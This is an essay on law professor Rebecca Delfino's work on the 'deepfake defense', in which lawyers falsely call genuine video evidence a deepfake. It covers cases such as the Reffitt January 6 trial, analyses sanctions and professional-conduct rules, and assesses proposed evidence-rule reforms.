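# Rebecca Delfino on the deepfake defense and lawyers' ethical duties

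## The liar's dividend and the first deepfake defenses in court, 2019 to 2022

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence to seem like a genuine record of a person or event. The name comes from an anonymous Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Free software soon let people with no technical training make similar videos. Courts rely heavily on recordings from security cameras, phones and police body cameras, and lawyers began to worry that fakes would pass as genuine evidence. The opposite worry is that a person caught on a genuine recording will call it a deepfake and jurors will believe the claim.

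Rebecca Delfino, associate dean of clinical programs and experiential learning at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, calls this tactic the "deepfake defense." She argues that lawyers can use it with little risk of punishment, and that the rules of procedure and professional conduct should change to stop them.

Delfino's argument rests on an idea that predates all of her cases. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) surveyed the harms they expected from the technology. The last harm they listed, which they thought different in kind, is that people stop believing in events that did happen, whereas in all the others people come to believe in events that never happened.

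The "liar's dividend" is Chesney and Citron's name for the benefit that deepfakes give to people who falsely deny real footage. Once fakes are good enough to fool an ordinary viewer, journalists, teachers and officials accurately warn the public that a convincing video may be false. Someone caught on a real video can then call it a fake. A few years earlier the denial would have sounded desperate, but viewers who have absorbed the warnings and cannot check the video may give it some credit. Chesney and Citron wrote that the dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". A liar could instead make a fake that contradicts the accusation, but they thought that a high-risk strategy because somebody might expose the forgery, a risk that a bare denial avoids.

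In 2019 the liar's dividend was a forecast, based on recent use of the phrase "fake news" and on research into how readily people accept convenient information. Delfino's 2023 Hastings Law Journal article, *Deepfakes on Trial*, adds an example from Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months after a stroke, and the government released a video of him to quiet rumors that he was dying or dead. Critics attacked the video as a deepfake, and the controversy helped set off a failed military coup. The episode is good evidence that deepfakes can spread doubt about a recording, but weaker evidence for the liar's dividend, because nobody involved was using the doubt to escape blame.

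### How a recording reaches a jury

Whether the liar's dividend helps a litigant in court depends partly on who decides that a recording is real. In American federal courts, the party offering a recording must first authenticate it. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what that party says it is. That evidence can be testimony from a witness who was present that the video matches what happened, distinctive details in the footage, or testimony about how the camera system works. Since 2017, a qualified person's written certificate has been able to replace live testimony for some machine-made records and for digital copies, where a "hash value" (an identifying number computed from the file) shows that the copy matches the original.

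The judge then decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. The threshold is low; a federal appeals court in 1994 called the burden "slight". If the party meets it, the jurors see the recording and decide for themselves whether it is genuine. Lawyers call the judge's question one of admissibility and the jury's one of weight.

This division of labor is fairly modern. English judges, and for a long time American ones, settled such factual questions themselves. The change came mostly from the 1920s on, and it rested on the assumption that jurors who conclude a letter is a forgery will naturally ignore what it says.

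A lawyer has two chances to call a recording fake. The first is to have it excluded, which is hard because the other side needs to show very little to get it admitted. But admitting the recording does not settle whether it is real, so the lawyer can raise the question again in cross-examination and closing argument, before jurors who have read about deepfakes.

In a deepfake defense, a lawyer calls a genuine recording fake. This differs from cases in which a lawyer has an honest doubt about what a recording shows, and from cases in which a party offers a fake as real. Delfino's example of a fake offered as real is a British custody dispute in which a mother produced audio of the father seeming to make threats. He used the file's metadata (the information stored with it about its origin and history) to show that software had falsified his voice.

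Honest doubts about digital evidence are hard to classify. At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin in November 2021, the prosecutor wanted to enlarge footage of a shooting by pinching the screen of an iPad. According to Ferraro and Gurney (2022), in *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is A Deepfake. Now What?*, the defense objected that Apple's software would add detail that the camera had not captured. The judge put the burden on the prosecution to show otherwise and allowed fifteen minutes to find an expert. No expert appeared, and the jury watched the original, unenlarged clips. Nobody had alleged forgery, and although the defense lawyer called algorithms "logarithms", it was reasonable to question what the software adds to an image.

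Delfino defines the deepfake defense as an allegation that genuine evidence is a deepfake. This includes allegations by lawyers who sincerely but wrongly suspect a real video is fake, though she mainly criticizes lawyers who know, or have reason to believe, that the evidence is real. In court, an honest doubt and a deepfake defense can sound identical, and a judge can't tell from a lawyer's words whether the recording is genuine or what the lawyer knows about it.

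### A cheerleader's denial

The first American case to attract wide attention involved public claims by prosecutors rather than a trial lawyer's tactics. In March 2021 prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, charged Raffaela Spone with harassing girls on her daughter's cheerleading team, and told the press that she had made deepfakes of them, including a video of one girl vaping. That girl said on national television, "That's not me in the video."

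The video was very probably authentic. Forensic experts who examined it thought it appeared authentic, though according to Delfino its poor quality ruled out a firm conclusion. Experts told Gizmodo that the scene was too intricate for the best AI models of the time, let alone for anything available to a suburban parent. On the day of the press conference, another teenager on the team told the district attorney that the video was real. Gizmodo Australia reported that after Spone's trial, the same teammate swore in an affidavit that she had seen it being filmed.

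The prosecution's deepfake claim turned out to rest on the lead officer's "naked eye" judgment. Prosecutors dropped the claim in May 2021, and Spone later went to trial without it. By then she had received death threats, and strangers around the world knew her as the "deepfake cheerleader mom".

Delfino treats the case as a version of the deepfake defense, though it is an unusual one, since the person denying the video was an alleged victim and the false claim served to accuse somebody else. It still closely follows the mechanism Chesney and Citron described. A teenager explained away an embarrassing video by calling it a deepfake. An officer found the claim believable because he had heard of deepfakes, and a prosecutor repeated it before anyone had tested the file.

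### What Guy Reffitt's lawyer told the jury

Delfino relies most on the trial of Guy Reffitt, a Texan linked to the Three Percenters militia movement and the first person tried over the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. In *Deepfake defense emergence needs ethical oversight*, a column for the legal newspaper Daily Journal, Delfino (2023) writes that Reffitt's lawyer told the jury that the evidence against him "was a 'deepfake'". The transcripts and courtroom reporting show that what happened was more complicated.

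Some of the worst evidence against Reffitt came from his own helmet camera. Jurors could hear him say that he was "packing heat" and meant to drag legislators out of the building. His lawyer, William Welch, did not try to keep the recordings out. When the government offered the two files on March 3, 2022, the judge asked for objections to each, and Welch said he had none, according to the court transcript (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2022). He asked only that the judge remind jurors that the government's written transcript of the audio was not evidence.

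Welch then cross-examined Stacy Shahrani, the FBI examiner who had extracted the files. He asked whether her team could tell if someone had edited a recording, and she said it depended. He asked whether she had heard of deepfakes. According to Ferraro and Gurney, she had, but was "woefully underprepared to answer any questions on it". The government objected, and Judge Dabney Friedrich asked Welch for his good-faith basis. He replied that he was going to ask whether anyone had altered the government's digital exhibits, and the judge let him go on. Shahrani said she had no reason to think any of the images were deepfakes, but also that she had not checked, and Welch stopped there.

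Welch began his closing argument on March 7 by conceding that his client was guilty of the lesser offense of being in a restricted area, but of nothing else (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Jury Trial*, 2022). He relied on some video himself, asking jurors to watch all of the Capitol Police footage of Reffitt on the steps and reminding them that both sides had agreed it was unaltered.

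The defense needed to defeat the allegation that Reffitt had carried a gun. Without a weapon, the restricted-area charge carried at most one year in prison instead of ten, and Reffitt had already spent a year in detention. A key piece of evidence for the gun was an enlarged, enhanced still from a journalist's video, showing a man from behind with a dark object at his hip. BuzzFeed News reported in *The Defense In The First Jan. 6 Trial's Closing Argument* that Welch contrasted the safeguards on the police footage with the lack of them elsewhere, and suggested that this image and other videos might be fakes. "You do not know who prepared them," he told the jurors. Michigan Public's report on the verdict, *In the first Jan. 6 trial, a jury found Capitol riot defendant...* (2022), said he argued that video could be a "deepfake" but presented no evidence for it.

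Delfino's sentence is therefore too strong. Welch seems to have raised a possibility rather than asserted a fact, and he raised it about some of the images while relying on others. Her column also presents the case as an example of defendants denying that they were present, although Welch conceded that Reffitt was, and it lists assaulting the police among the charges, although Reffitt faced no assault charge. The corrected account still gives her reason for concern. With no expert and no sign of tampering, Welch invited the jury to wonder whether some of the images were authentic. He did so through questions, which are difficult to challenge as false, and a remark about what jurors did not know.

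On March 8 the jury nevertheless convicted Reffitt on all five counts, including the two that depended on a firearm, and he later received a sentence of more than seven years. It is unclear how much the verdict shows about deepfake arguments, because the jurors also had Reffitt's own boasts and the testimony of a man who had traveled with him, and may not have needed the disputed still.

### Doolin's objection

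Joshua Doolin, another January 6 defendant, raised the same doubt with the judge before trial. In the summer of 2022, prosecutors asked the court to authenticate videos of him available on YouTube. Doolin refused to agree that they were authentic. He accepted that the threshold for authentication was low, but argued that publicly posted video with no chain of custody (no record of who had held the file, and when) should not meet it now that tools for making deepfakes were "widely available and insidious".

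His examples were fake videos of Barack Obama from 2017 and a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. None of them had any connection with the footage of him. The Pelosi video was a real recording that someone had slowed down, not a deepfake. The complaint about chain of custody was an ordinary one that a lawyer could have made before deepfakes existed, and the rest of the argument was only that videos can be faked.

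The government responded by matching points in the YouTube video to Capitol surveillance and police body camera footage. It did not dispute that deepfakes were possible, but said that argument went to the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. The court had not ruled when Ferraro and Gurney wrote in December 2022. The government's answer is sound under Rule 901, but it leaves the deepfake question to the jury, where Delfino least wants it. She later told NPR, in an interview that Loyola Marymount University quotes, that lawyers can simply "run this up the flagpole" and see what happens.

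### Three problems, one left for later

Delfino's Hastings article, which appeared in February 2023, identifies three problems that deepfakes cause in court. The first is proof. Showing that a recording is real or fake may take a forensic expert, and she cites typical fees of $5,000 to $15,000, with some cases exceeding $100,000. A criminal defendant facing a convincing fake may be unable to pay for the analysis that would expose it. In NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), an article from an association of court leaders, she calls the question of who pays "an access-to-justice issue".

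The deepfake defense is the second problem, and in early 2023 Delfino had few examples of it. She wrote that it would reach the courts in the foreseeable future "if it has not already", mentioned Reffitt's trial in a footnote and used Spone's case as her illustration. Neither case included a finding that a lawyer had knowingly called a genuine recording fake.

Her third concern is juror skepticism. Jurors who know about deepfakes may doubt real footage without any prompting, or expect technical proof of every clip. In one experiment she cites, by Nils Köbis and colleagues, more than 200 people could not reliably tell deepfakes from genuine videos, even with a warning or a cash incentive, and they tended to mistake fakes for real videos. In another, from 2010, nearly half of the students shown a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating were willing to testify that they had seen it happen,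 compared with one in ten of those who had only heard about it. These results are alarming for the problem of proof, but they come close to contradicting her point about skepticism because they show people believing video too easily. Her case that jurors will come to doubt genuine recordings rests at this stage on other commentators' predictions.

The article's main remedy is a new evidence rule that would let the judge alone decide whether a recording is authentic. Delfino discusses lawyers' conduct only briefly, noting that some may exploit suspicion about evidence "even when they have reason to believe it is genuine". She says this may call for sanctions and professional discipline, but that the subject is beyond the article's scope. She discussed it that same month in the Daily Journal column.

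## Delfino's case that existing rules leave a gap, 2023 to 2024

Delfino's column appeared on February 10, 2023. The full version, *The Deepfake Defense*, followed in 2024 in volume 84 of the Ohio State Law Journal.

In the column, Delfino accepts that American law has several ways to punish a lawyer who abuses a trial. Judges can impose sanctions, people the lawyer harms can sue, and state authorities can discipline the lawyer. But she finds a weakness in each and argues that none offers "a clear or direct response" to a lawyer who calls genuine evidence a deepfake.

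### Sanctions and lawsuits

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the best known of these tools. A lawyer who presents a "pleading, written motion, or other paper" to a federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal arguments are not frivolous. The lawyer also certifies that evidence supports its factual claims and that its denials of the other side's factual claims are "warranted on the evidence". A judge who finds a violation can fine the lawyer or, in some circumstances, order payment of the other side's legal fees.

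Delfino objects that Rule 11 applies to signed papers and not to speech. A lawyer who wants to exploit doubts about a video can wait for closing argument, where there is nothing to sign. She is right about closing argument, though the rule is slightly broader than she suggests. Since 1993 it has also covered "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who files a baseless motion and then defends it at a hearing is still answerable. The committee that drafted the change said it did not intend the rule to cover points a lawyer first raises orally, because people speaking without time to reflect say things they would not write.

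A bigger limit, which Delfino doesn't mention in the column, is that Rule 11 belongs to the civil rules. Federal criminal procedure has no equivalent certification, so the rule could not have applied to Reffitt's lawyer, whatever he had filed.

Rule 11 may be a weak deterrent even for written papers. A U.S. District Court in Florida (2025) quoted the rule's certification in a case about two lawyers who had signed a filing that cited a case invented by an AI tool. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, questions how well the rule deters such filings, given that *Mata v. Avianca*, the first federal case about them, was supposed to be a warning. An invented citation is also much easier to catch than a sly remark to a jury, since anyone can look up the case and the lawyer's signature is on the page.

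Section 1927 of Title 28 of the US Code isn't limited to written filings. It allows a court to charge a lawyer personally for the extra costs and fees when the lawyer "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously". "Any case" includes criminal trials. Delfino doesn't cite the section by number in the column, but she calls for clearer law on "unreasonable and vexatious trial conduct" and says that courts do not "uniformly or regularly" apply such tools to oral argument.

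Judges sometimes invoke section 1927 over lawyers' conduct outside written filings. FindLaw reported that in the activist Laura Loomer's suit against the comedian Bill Maher, a magistrate judge cited it, along with Rule 11 and a local rule, when he signaled that he might penalize lawyers for their behavior at depositions. But the statute is about added expense. A sentence in a closing argument can mislead a jury without lengthening the trial, which leaves no excess costs to charge.

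A court also has inherent power to punish misconduct in the cases before it, without relying on any rule or statute. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a sanction of nearly $1 million on this basis against a litigant who had acted in bad faith, while warning judges to use the power with restraint. Delfino concedes that the power is broad, but argues that judges have been reluctant to sanction lawyers for what they say, especially in oral argument, and may not act without a specific prohibition to back them up. She gives no cases or figures for this in the column, so it is hard to know how reluctant they are. Her claim is about judges' willingness to act, since a judge who was sure that a lawyer had knowingly lied to a jury about a video could already punish that lawyer.

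If a lawyer tells the jury that a bystander forged her video, the bystander has the best reason to pursue the lawyer but cannot recover damages. The statement could be defamation outside court, but in court the litigation privilege gives the lawyer immunity from civil liability for it, and Delfino says that a fraud claim would meet the same obstacle. The privilege exists so that lawyers can press a client's case without fear of being sued by everyone they offend. It does not protect them from court sanctions or professional discipline, so it does not make the tactic proper.

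### What the Model Rules cover

The remaining option is discipline by the states, which license lawyers and set the rules for their conduct, mostly by adapting the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Delfino concentrates on Model Rule 3.3, the duty of candor to the tribunal. It bars lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, or offering evidence that "the lawyer knows to be false". A lawyer who only reasonably believes that evidence is false may refuse to offer it, unless it is a criminal defendant's own testimony.

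The part about evidence is aimed at lawyers who introduce fakes in court. A lawyer who attacks a genuine video usually offers no evidence, unless he calls his client or an expert to testify falsely that it is fake. Delfino finds no express limit in the Model Rules on challenging evidence as a deepfake, and no commentary on the subject. She also calls the rules "opaque and underenforced" and says past misconduct cases show no consensus on when a lawyer may ethically deceive.

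She goes further and writes that "nothing in the ethical rules" stops a lawyer from using the tactic. As it stands, this can't be right, because by her own account Rule 3.3 forbids false statements of fact to a tribunal, and "this video is a deepfake" is a statement of fact. Three other rules, which she doesn't discuss in the column, are also relevant to the tactic.

Model Rule 3.1 bars a lawyer from asserting or disputing an issue without a non-frivolous "basis in law and fact", though a criminal defense lawyer may still "require that every element of the case be established". Under Model Rule 3.4(e), a lawyer in trial must not "allude to any matter" that the lawyer does not reasonably believe is relevant, or "that will not be supported by admissible evidence". The word "allude" covers hints as well as assertions. Model Rule 8.4(c), the broadest of the three, prohibits conduct "involving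 dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation".

The preamble to the Model Rules says that an advocate "zealously asserts the client's position under the rules of the adversary system". Delfino thinks this norm invites lawyers to exploit jurors' suspicions, since attacking the other side's evidence is part of the job. Justice Byron White wrote in *United States v. Wade* (1967) that a defense lawyer who can confuse even a truthful witness will normally do so, and that the system permits or requires conduct with "little, if any, relation to the search for truth". But under the preamble, lawyers should also further public confidence in the justice system, and in *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986) the Supreme Court limited a defense lawyer's duty to "legitimate, lawful conduct". Neither the preamble nor the two opinions settle how far a lawyer may rely on a doubt that she does not share.

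### Four ways to attack a genuine video

Suppose a neighbor's phone video shows a landlord pushing a tenant down the stairs. The landlord privately tells his lawyer that the video is accurate, so she knows it is genuine. The tenant sues in federal court, in a state that has adopted the Model Rules unchanged. The lawyer could move to exclude the video as a fake. She could tell the jury that it is a deepfake, or that they cannot be sure it isn't. Or she could simply ask the neighbor on cross-examination whether phones can make deepfakes.

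Table entries with Delfino's name follow from her column. The others are inferences from the wording of the rules, and a court could reasonably disagree with some.

| Rule | Motion calling the video fake | "This is a deepfake" | "You cannot be sure it is not" | Question about phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Applies (Delfino); probable violation | Out of reach (Delfino) | Out of reach (Delfino) | Out of reach (Delfino) |
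| Section 1927 | Possible, if the motion adds costs | Uneven use (Delfino); few added costs | Uneven use (Delfino); few added costs | Very unlikely |
| Inherent power | Available for bad faith | Available, but judges hesitate (Delfino) | Available, but judges hesitate (Delfino) | Unlikely |
| Defamation or fraud suit | Privilege blocks it (Delfino) | Privilege blocks it (Delfino) | Privilege blocks it (Delfino) | Privilege blocks it (Delfino) |
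| Model Rule 3.3 | Violation | Violation | Probably no violation | No violation |
| Model Rule 3.1 | Violation | Violation | Probable violation | Arguable |
| Model Rule 3.4(e) | Does not apply before trial | Violation | Probable violation | Arguable |
| Model Rule 8.4(c) | Violation | Violation | Arguable | Doubtful |

The motion is the easiest to punish, because the lawyer has signed a denial of something she knows to be true. But if the tenant's side asks for sanctions under Rule 11, she can avoid them by withdrawing the motion within 21 days. By then the tenant may have paid a forensic expert thousands of dollars, which the tenant might be able to recover under section 1927.

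As Delfino says, Rule 11 does not apply to the flat statement to the jury, but the professional rules still do. Under the American Bar Association's commentary on Rule 3.3, a lawyer may assert something in open court on her own knowledge only if she knows it is true or believes it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. This limit covers closing arguments too, since they are made in open court.

"You cannot be sure it is not" is harder to deal with because it is literally true of almost any recording, so Rule 3.3 hardly applies. Rule 3.4(e) fits better, because the lawyer is alluding to a forgery for which she has no evidence. She would answer that she alluded only to weaknesses in the tenant's proof, which is what closing arguments are for. It is also debatable whether the remark is deceit under Rule 8.4(c). Under the Association's commentary on Rule 4.1, which covers statements to people other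 than the court, a partly true but misleading statement is a misrepresentation if it is equivalent to a false one.

The question about phones is the hardest. The lawyer asserts nothing by asking it, the truthful answer is yes, and that answer is evidence for the only thing the lawyer has alluded to. The remaining objection is relevance, since what phones can do matters only if there is some reason to doubt this video, and this lawyer knows of none. A judge can stop the question by demanding a good-faith basis for it, though the judge at Reffitt's trial asked for one and then allowed the questions.

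The same questions can be proper. In *Litigation Strategies for Dealing with "Deepfake" Evidence in Federal Court* (2025), a guide for lawyers who suspect that the other side's recording is fake, Delfino recommends using cross-examination to "build the jury's skepticism" about it. She suggests asking whether the witness has altered videos before and whether the witness owns any apps for altering recordings. A lawyer with real suspicions ought to ask these questions, but the landlord's lawyer could ask them too, and the two transcripts would look identical.

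Delfino's wording has also become looser. In July 2025, in Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, she described the deepfake defense as an assertion that "seemingly genuine evidence has been digitally falsified". That description would also cover an honest and correct challenge, so a workable ban has to depend on what the lawyer knows or believes.

### The reply that lawyers already have these duties

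Riana Pfefferkorn, then at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, had considered the tactic before Delfino's column and thought that existing rules probably forbade it. In *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom*, Pfefferkorn (2020) wrote that lawyers "would likely cross an ethical line" if they attacked a properly admitted video without reasonably believing it was fake, simply to weaken the other side's case. She relied on Rule 3.1 and on the parts of Rule 11 that deal with improper purposes, frivolous arguments and baseless denials. Her standard is quite demanding, because it would cover a lawyer who has no view on whether the video is real as well as one who knows it is.

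Later writers have mostly relied on Rule 3.1. In a 2025 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Mitchell urges judges to remind lawyers that the rule prohibits frivolous deepfake claims. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, cites both the rule and Maryland's version of it. The Tech-Savvy Lawyer, a legal technology blog, instead cites Rules 3.3 and 8.4(c) and says that knowingly casting doubt on real evidence corrupts the judicial process. Vuong, in *Legal Ethics Amid Technological Change*, reports that a 2025 American Bar Association panel took the general view that lawyers' ethical duties, including candor, stay the same as technology changes.

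This reply is convincing for flat falsehoods in civil cases. If the landlord's lawyer tells the jury that the video is a deepfake when she knows it is real, she breaks several existing rules. Courts don't need a special rule about deepfakes to cover this, just as they don't need one for a lawyer who knowingly calls a genuine letter a forgery. In an NPR interview that Loyola Marymount University quotes, Delfino called the present situation "sort of like the wild, wild west". That is too pessimistic for a lie of this kind, at least about what the rules forbid.

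A rule against frivolous contentions is harder to apply to insinuation, and Pfefferkorn concedes part of the problem in a footnote. She takes her definition of "frivolous" from a 1990 federal appeals decision, which described it as "both baseless and made without a reasonable and competent inquiry", and she writes that this leaves "ample wiggle room" in disputes over evidence. A lawyer who says only that jurors cannot be sure the evidence is real has hardly made a claim that anyone could show to be baseless.

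The reply weakens further if prosecutors charge the landlord with assault. Rule 11 no longer applies, and the exception in Rule 3.1 lets his lawyer make the prosecution prove every element of the offense, including that he is the man on the stairs, even if she knows that he is. Rule 3.3 still applies, so she may not tell the jury that the video is fake. But telling jurors "you cannot be sure" now comes close to restating the reasonable doubt standard, which Pfefferkorn expects to make the tactic especially tempting for defense lawyers. Reffitt's and Spone's cases were both criminal. The writers who rely on Rule 3.1 therefore rely on a rule with an exception for the lawyers who have the most reason to try the deepfake defense.

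It is also hard to prove what a lawyer knew. "Knowingly" in the Model Rules means actual knowledge, though a disciplinary authority may infer it from the circumstances. The landlord's lawyer knows the video is genuine because her client told her so, but attorney-client privilege ordinarily keeps the tenant's side from asking about that conversation. If she had taken care never to ask him, she might not know at all. Under the commentary on Rule 3.3, lawyers should resolve doubts about evidence in the client's favor, as long as they do not ignore an obvious falsehood. That advice concerns evidence a lawyer offers, but a lawyer who is unsure about an opponent's video will probably give her client at least as much benefit of the doubt.

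Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, question whether the deepfake defense is a problem. They point out that any item of evidence can be attacked, and that a claim of fakery means little without credible evidence behind it. If the public comes to distrust video, they argue, jurors should bring that distrust to court, and this would be "the system working as intended". The argument is persuasive as a defense of lawyers with honest doubts, but less so for the landlord's lawyer, who knows that her suggestion is false and hopes jurors will not insist on evidence for it.

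Diamantis and colleagues have little faith in legal penalties either. They note that the authorities seldom enforce perjury penalties, and that a promise to tell the truth has never done much to prevent lying. In discussing proposed bans on deepfakes, they conclude that another rule against deception would probably add little. Delfino also starts from weak enforcement, in her case of lawyers' duties, but concludes that the rules should address the deepfake defense by name.

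## Her proposed reforms and the response of rule-makers, 2023 to 2026

Delfino ends her Daily Journal column by asking for three changes. She wants procedural rules such as Rule 11 to cover lawyers' oral statements, the law to state more clearly that vexatious trial conduct includes the deepfake defense, and the Model Rules to be revised to address arguments that exploit the existence of deepfakes. She gives each change one sentence and drafts no text, so their effect would depend on how others word them.

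### Three changes to the rules for lawyers

Extending Rule 11 would hold closing arguments to the same standard as signed motions. It would also make proving what a lawyer knew less of a problem, because the rule requires her to make a reasonable inquiry and to have evidence that supports her claim. In the example of the landlord and the staircase video, the tenant would only have to show that the landlord's lawyer had no evidence of forgery when she told jurors that the video was a deepfake.

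The rest of Rule 11 suits speech poorly. The 21-day period for withdrawing a paper doesn't work for closing arguments, since jurors may reach a verdict an hour later. The rule also permits denials "reasonably based on belief or a lack of information" if the lawyer identifies them as such, and "you cannot be sure the video is real" is arguably such a denial. Criminal trials would need a separate rule.

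Delfino's second proposed change addresses judges' uneven use of section 1927 against oral argument. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a violation requires bad faith or only recklessness, and Congress could settle on recklessness, which is easier to prove. But unless Congress also dropped the requirement that the conduct create extra costs, the section would still not cover most closing arguments.

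Of Delfino's proposals, only the change to the Model Rules directly targets insinuation, and it would also bind criminal defense lawyers. But her phrase "arguments exploiting the existence of deepfake evidence" is too broad to enact. It would cover a lawyer who reminds jurors how easy fakes are to make, even when the client truthfully says that a recording is fake.

The rule would therefore have to specify what a lawyer must have known or believed to violate it. Attorney-client privilege would make a ban limited to actual knowledge hard to enforce, and a "should have known" standard would be easier. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Experts Weigh Rule Changes for Deepfake Evidence*, one commentator wants to add that standard to Model Rule 3.3 for lawyers who offer manipulated evidence. Those lawyers can ask their own clients for the original file, but a lawyer who challenges the other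 side's video may have only a copy and her client's word.

A better rule might require lawyers to have a good-faith factual basis for suggesting to jurors that a particular recording is fake. The landlord's lawyer, who has no such basis, would violate this rule, and no one would need to ask what her client told her. Pfefferkorn thought the existing rules already required something close to this, so the main gain would be clarity. The rule would probably still need an exception for criminal defense lawyers, like the one in Rule 3.1.

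### Taking authenticity away from the jury

In her Hastings article, Delfino proposes that the judge alone decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic, tell jurors not to question its authenticity, and limit lawyers' attempts to exploit the existence of deepfakes. She reasons that lawyers would gain little by making jurors doubt a recording if jurors had no say in whether it is real.

Delfino's proposed Rule 901(c), which she repeats in a submission to the federal rule-makers (Delfino, 2025), would set aside the usual standard for audiovisual evidence, under which judges decide only whether a reasonable jury could find a recording genuine. The proposed rule ends, "The court must decide any question about whether the evidence is admissible," so judges would have to decide for themselves whether the recording is genuine.

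This reform would work against the deepfake defense even if no one could prove misconduct by the lawyer, but it is also the most likely to conflict with a criminal defendant's rights. In *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986), a trial judge ruled that a teenager had confessed voluntarily, then stopped him from telling jurors how the police had obtained the confession. The Supreme Court held that this denied him a fair opportunity to present a defense, since the judge's ruling did not settle whether the confession was believable. A defendant could make a similar argument about a video that a judge has found authentic. If the video is the only evidence of who pushed the tenant, telling jurors to accept it as genuine comes close to telling them to convict.

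Delfino (2025), in *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*, keeps the decision with the judge but narrows the rule. The 2023 version applied to all audiovisual evidence, even if nobody had questioned it. Under the revised version, the party offering a recording must meet a stricter test, of reliability as well as authenticity, only after the other side raises a credible challenge. Delfino also distinguishes generative AI, which produces new content, from other kinds of AI to keep the rule from reaching too far.

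She defends the judge's role by citing research that she believes shows judges assess digital evidence better than jurors do. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier are more doubtful about human judgment in general. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), they write that the evidence rules rest on an unstated premise that the people who decide authenticity can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough, or at least recognize when they can't. That premise applies to judges as much as to jurors.

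In September 2025, in the California housing case *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes and dismissed their suit. The judge also doubted other exhibits but admitted to lacking the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic, according to Matthewman's *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*. A rule that makes judges decide whether evidence is authentic will not work without some way to pay for expert help.

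### Who pays for the expert

Delfino addressed the cost problem in her July 2025 column for Law360. In American courts, each side normally pays its own expenses. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Crawford Fitting Co. v. J.T. Gibbons* (1987), a winning party can recover only nominal attendance and travel fees for its expert witnesses, unless Congress has authorized more. A judge can appoint a neutral expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, but the parties typically split the bill.

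Delfino proposes that the "deepfake proponent pays". A party that introduces a deepfake, or alleges that the other side's evidence is one, would presumptively bear the initial cost of forensic analysis and any hearing. That party could avoid this cost by showing both financial hardship and a good-faith basis for the claim. In that case, the judge could make the other side pay or appoint a neutral expert at the court's expense. Delfino also wants Congress to amend the statutes on recoverable costs, sections 1920 and 1821 of Title 28, to include expert fees for AI evidence and digital forensics.

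The good-faith condition is sensible because it gives a poor litigant with real suspicions a way to have a recording tested. The proposal is weaker as a deterrent. A large company would hardly notice a forensic bill of $15,000, and if a lawyer waits until closing argument to hint at forgery, there is no analysis to pay for.

A further problem is that Delfino does not limit the presumption to civil suits. Making criminal defendants pay to test the prosecution's evidence would be strange and perhaps unconstitutional. Federal law already lets judges authorize public money for experts that a poor defendant needs, so the gap she describes is widest in civil litigation.

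### Stopping the argument before jurors hear it

Matthewman, the chief magistrate judge of the federal court in southern Florida and a former criminal defense lawyer, treats the deepfake defense as a problem separate from fake evidence in his 2026 article. In one of his examples, a video shows the plaintiff in a slip-and-fall case plainly staging the fall. The plaintiff's lawyer tells jurors, with no factual support, that the defendant could easily have manipulated the footage.

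This part of the article is headed as a call for new jury instructions, but Matthewman relies at least as much on pretrial motions. He says a party that expects a baseless deepfake claim should raise the issue as early as possible, and the judge may then forbid the argument. If the claim has a good-faith basis, such as a real gap in the chain of custody, the judge may allow the argument and give jurors a cautionary instruction. Matthewman doesn't draft an instruction about false claims. The instruction he quotes, from commentary on a different proposed rule, would tell jurors that machine-generated evidence is neither reliable nor unreliable simply because a machine produced it.

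Matthewman's approach has a practical advantage over professional discipline because the judge asks what evidence supports the claim, and nobody has to prove what the lawyer knew. If there is no evidence, jurors never hear the argument. But the approach depends on the other side anticipating the claim. Reffitt's lawyer accepted both helmet-camera files without objection before he asked a witness about deepfakes, so prosecutors would have had little reason to file a motion.

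Matthewman suggests two stages for formal challenges to AI evidence. The challenger would first need something like reasonable suspicion or probable cause to believe the item is fake or otherwise inadmissible. The party offering the item would then have to show, roughly, that it is more likely than not sound. He expects the first stage to require expert or direct testimony, which could shut out people who are telling the truth.

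One of his own examples shows the danger. Melissa Sims, arrested in Florida on a domestic violence charge, said that her boyfriend had scratched and punched himself and used AI to make a video of her attacking him. She was acquitted in December 2025. The acquittal doesn't establish that the video was fake, but a defendant in her position may at first have only her own account to offer.

### The federal committee's draft

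The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel mostly of judges and lawyers, proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence. In 2024 it considered Delfino's original rule and another by retired federal judge Paul Grimm and professor Maura Grossman. It advanced neither, according to *AI Is Coming, But the Rules Aren’t Ready*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Delfino was among the critics of the delay, while Grimm thought the committee was right to move carefully but wanted some change.

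That November the committee agreed to draft a deepfake rule after all, Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) reported. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) included Delfino's revised proposal in the papers for its May 2025 meeting.

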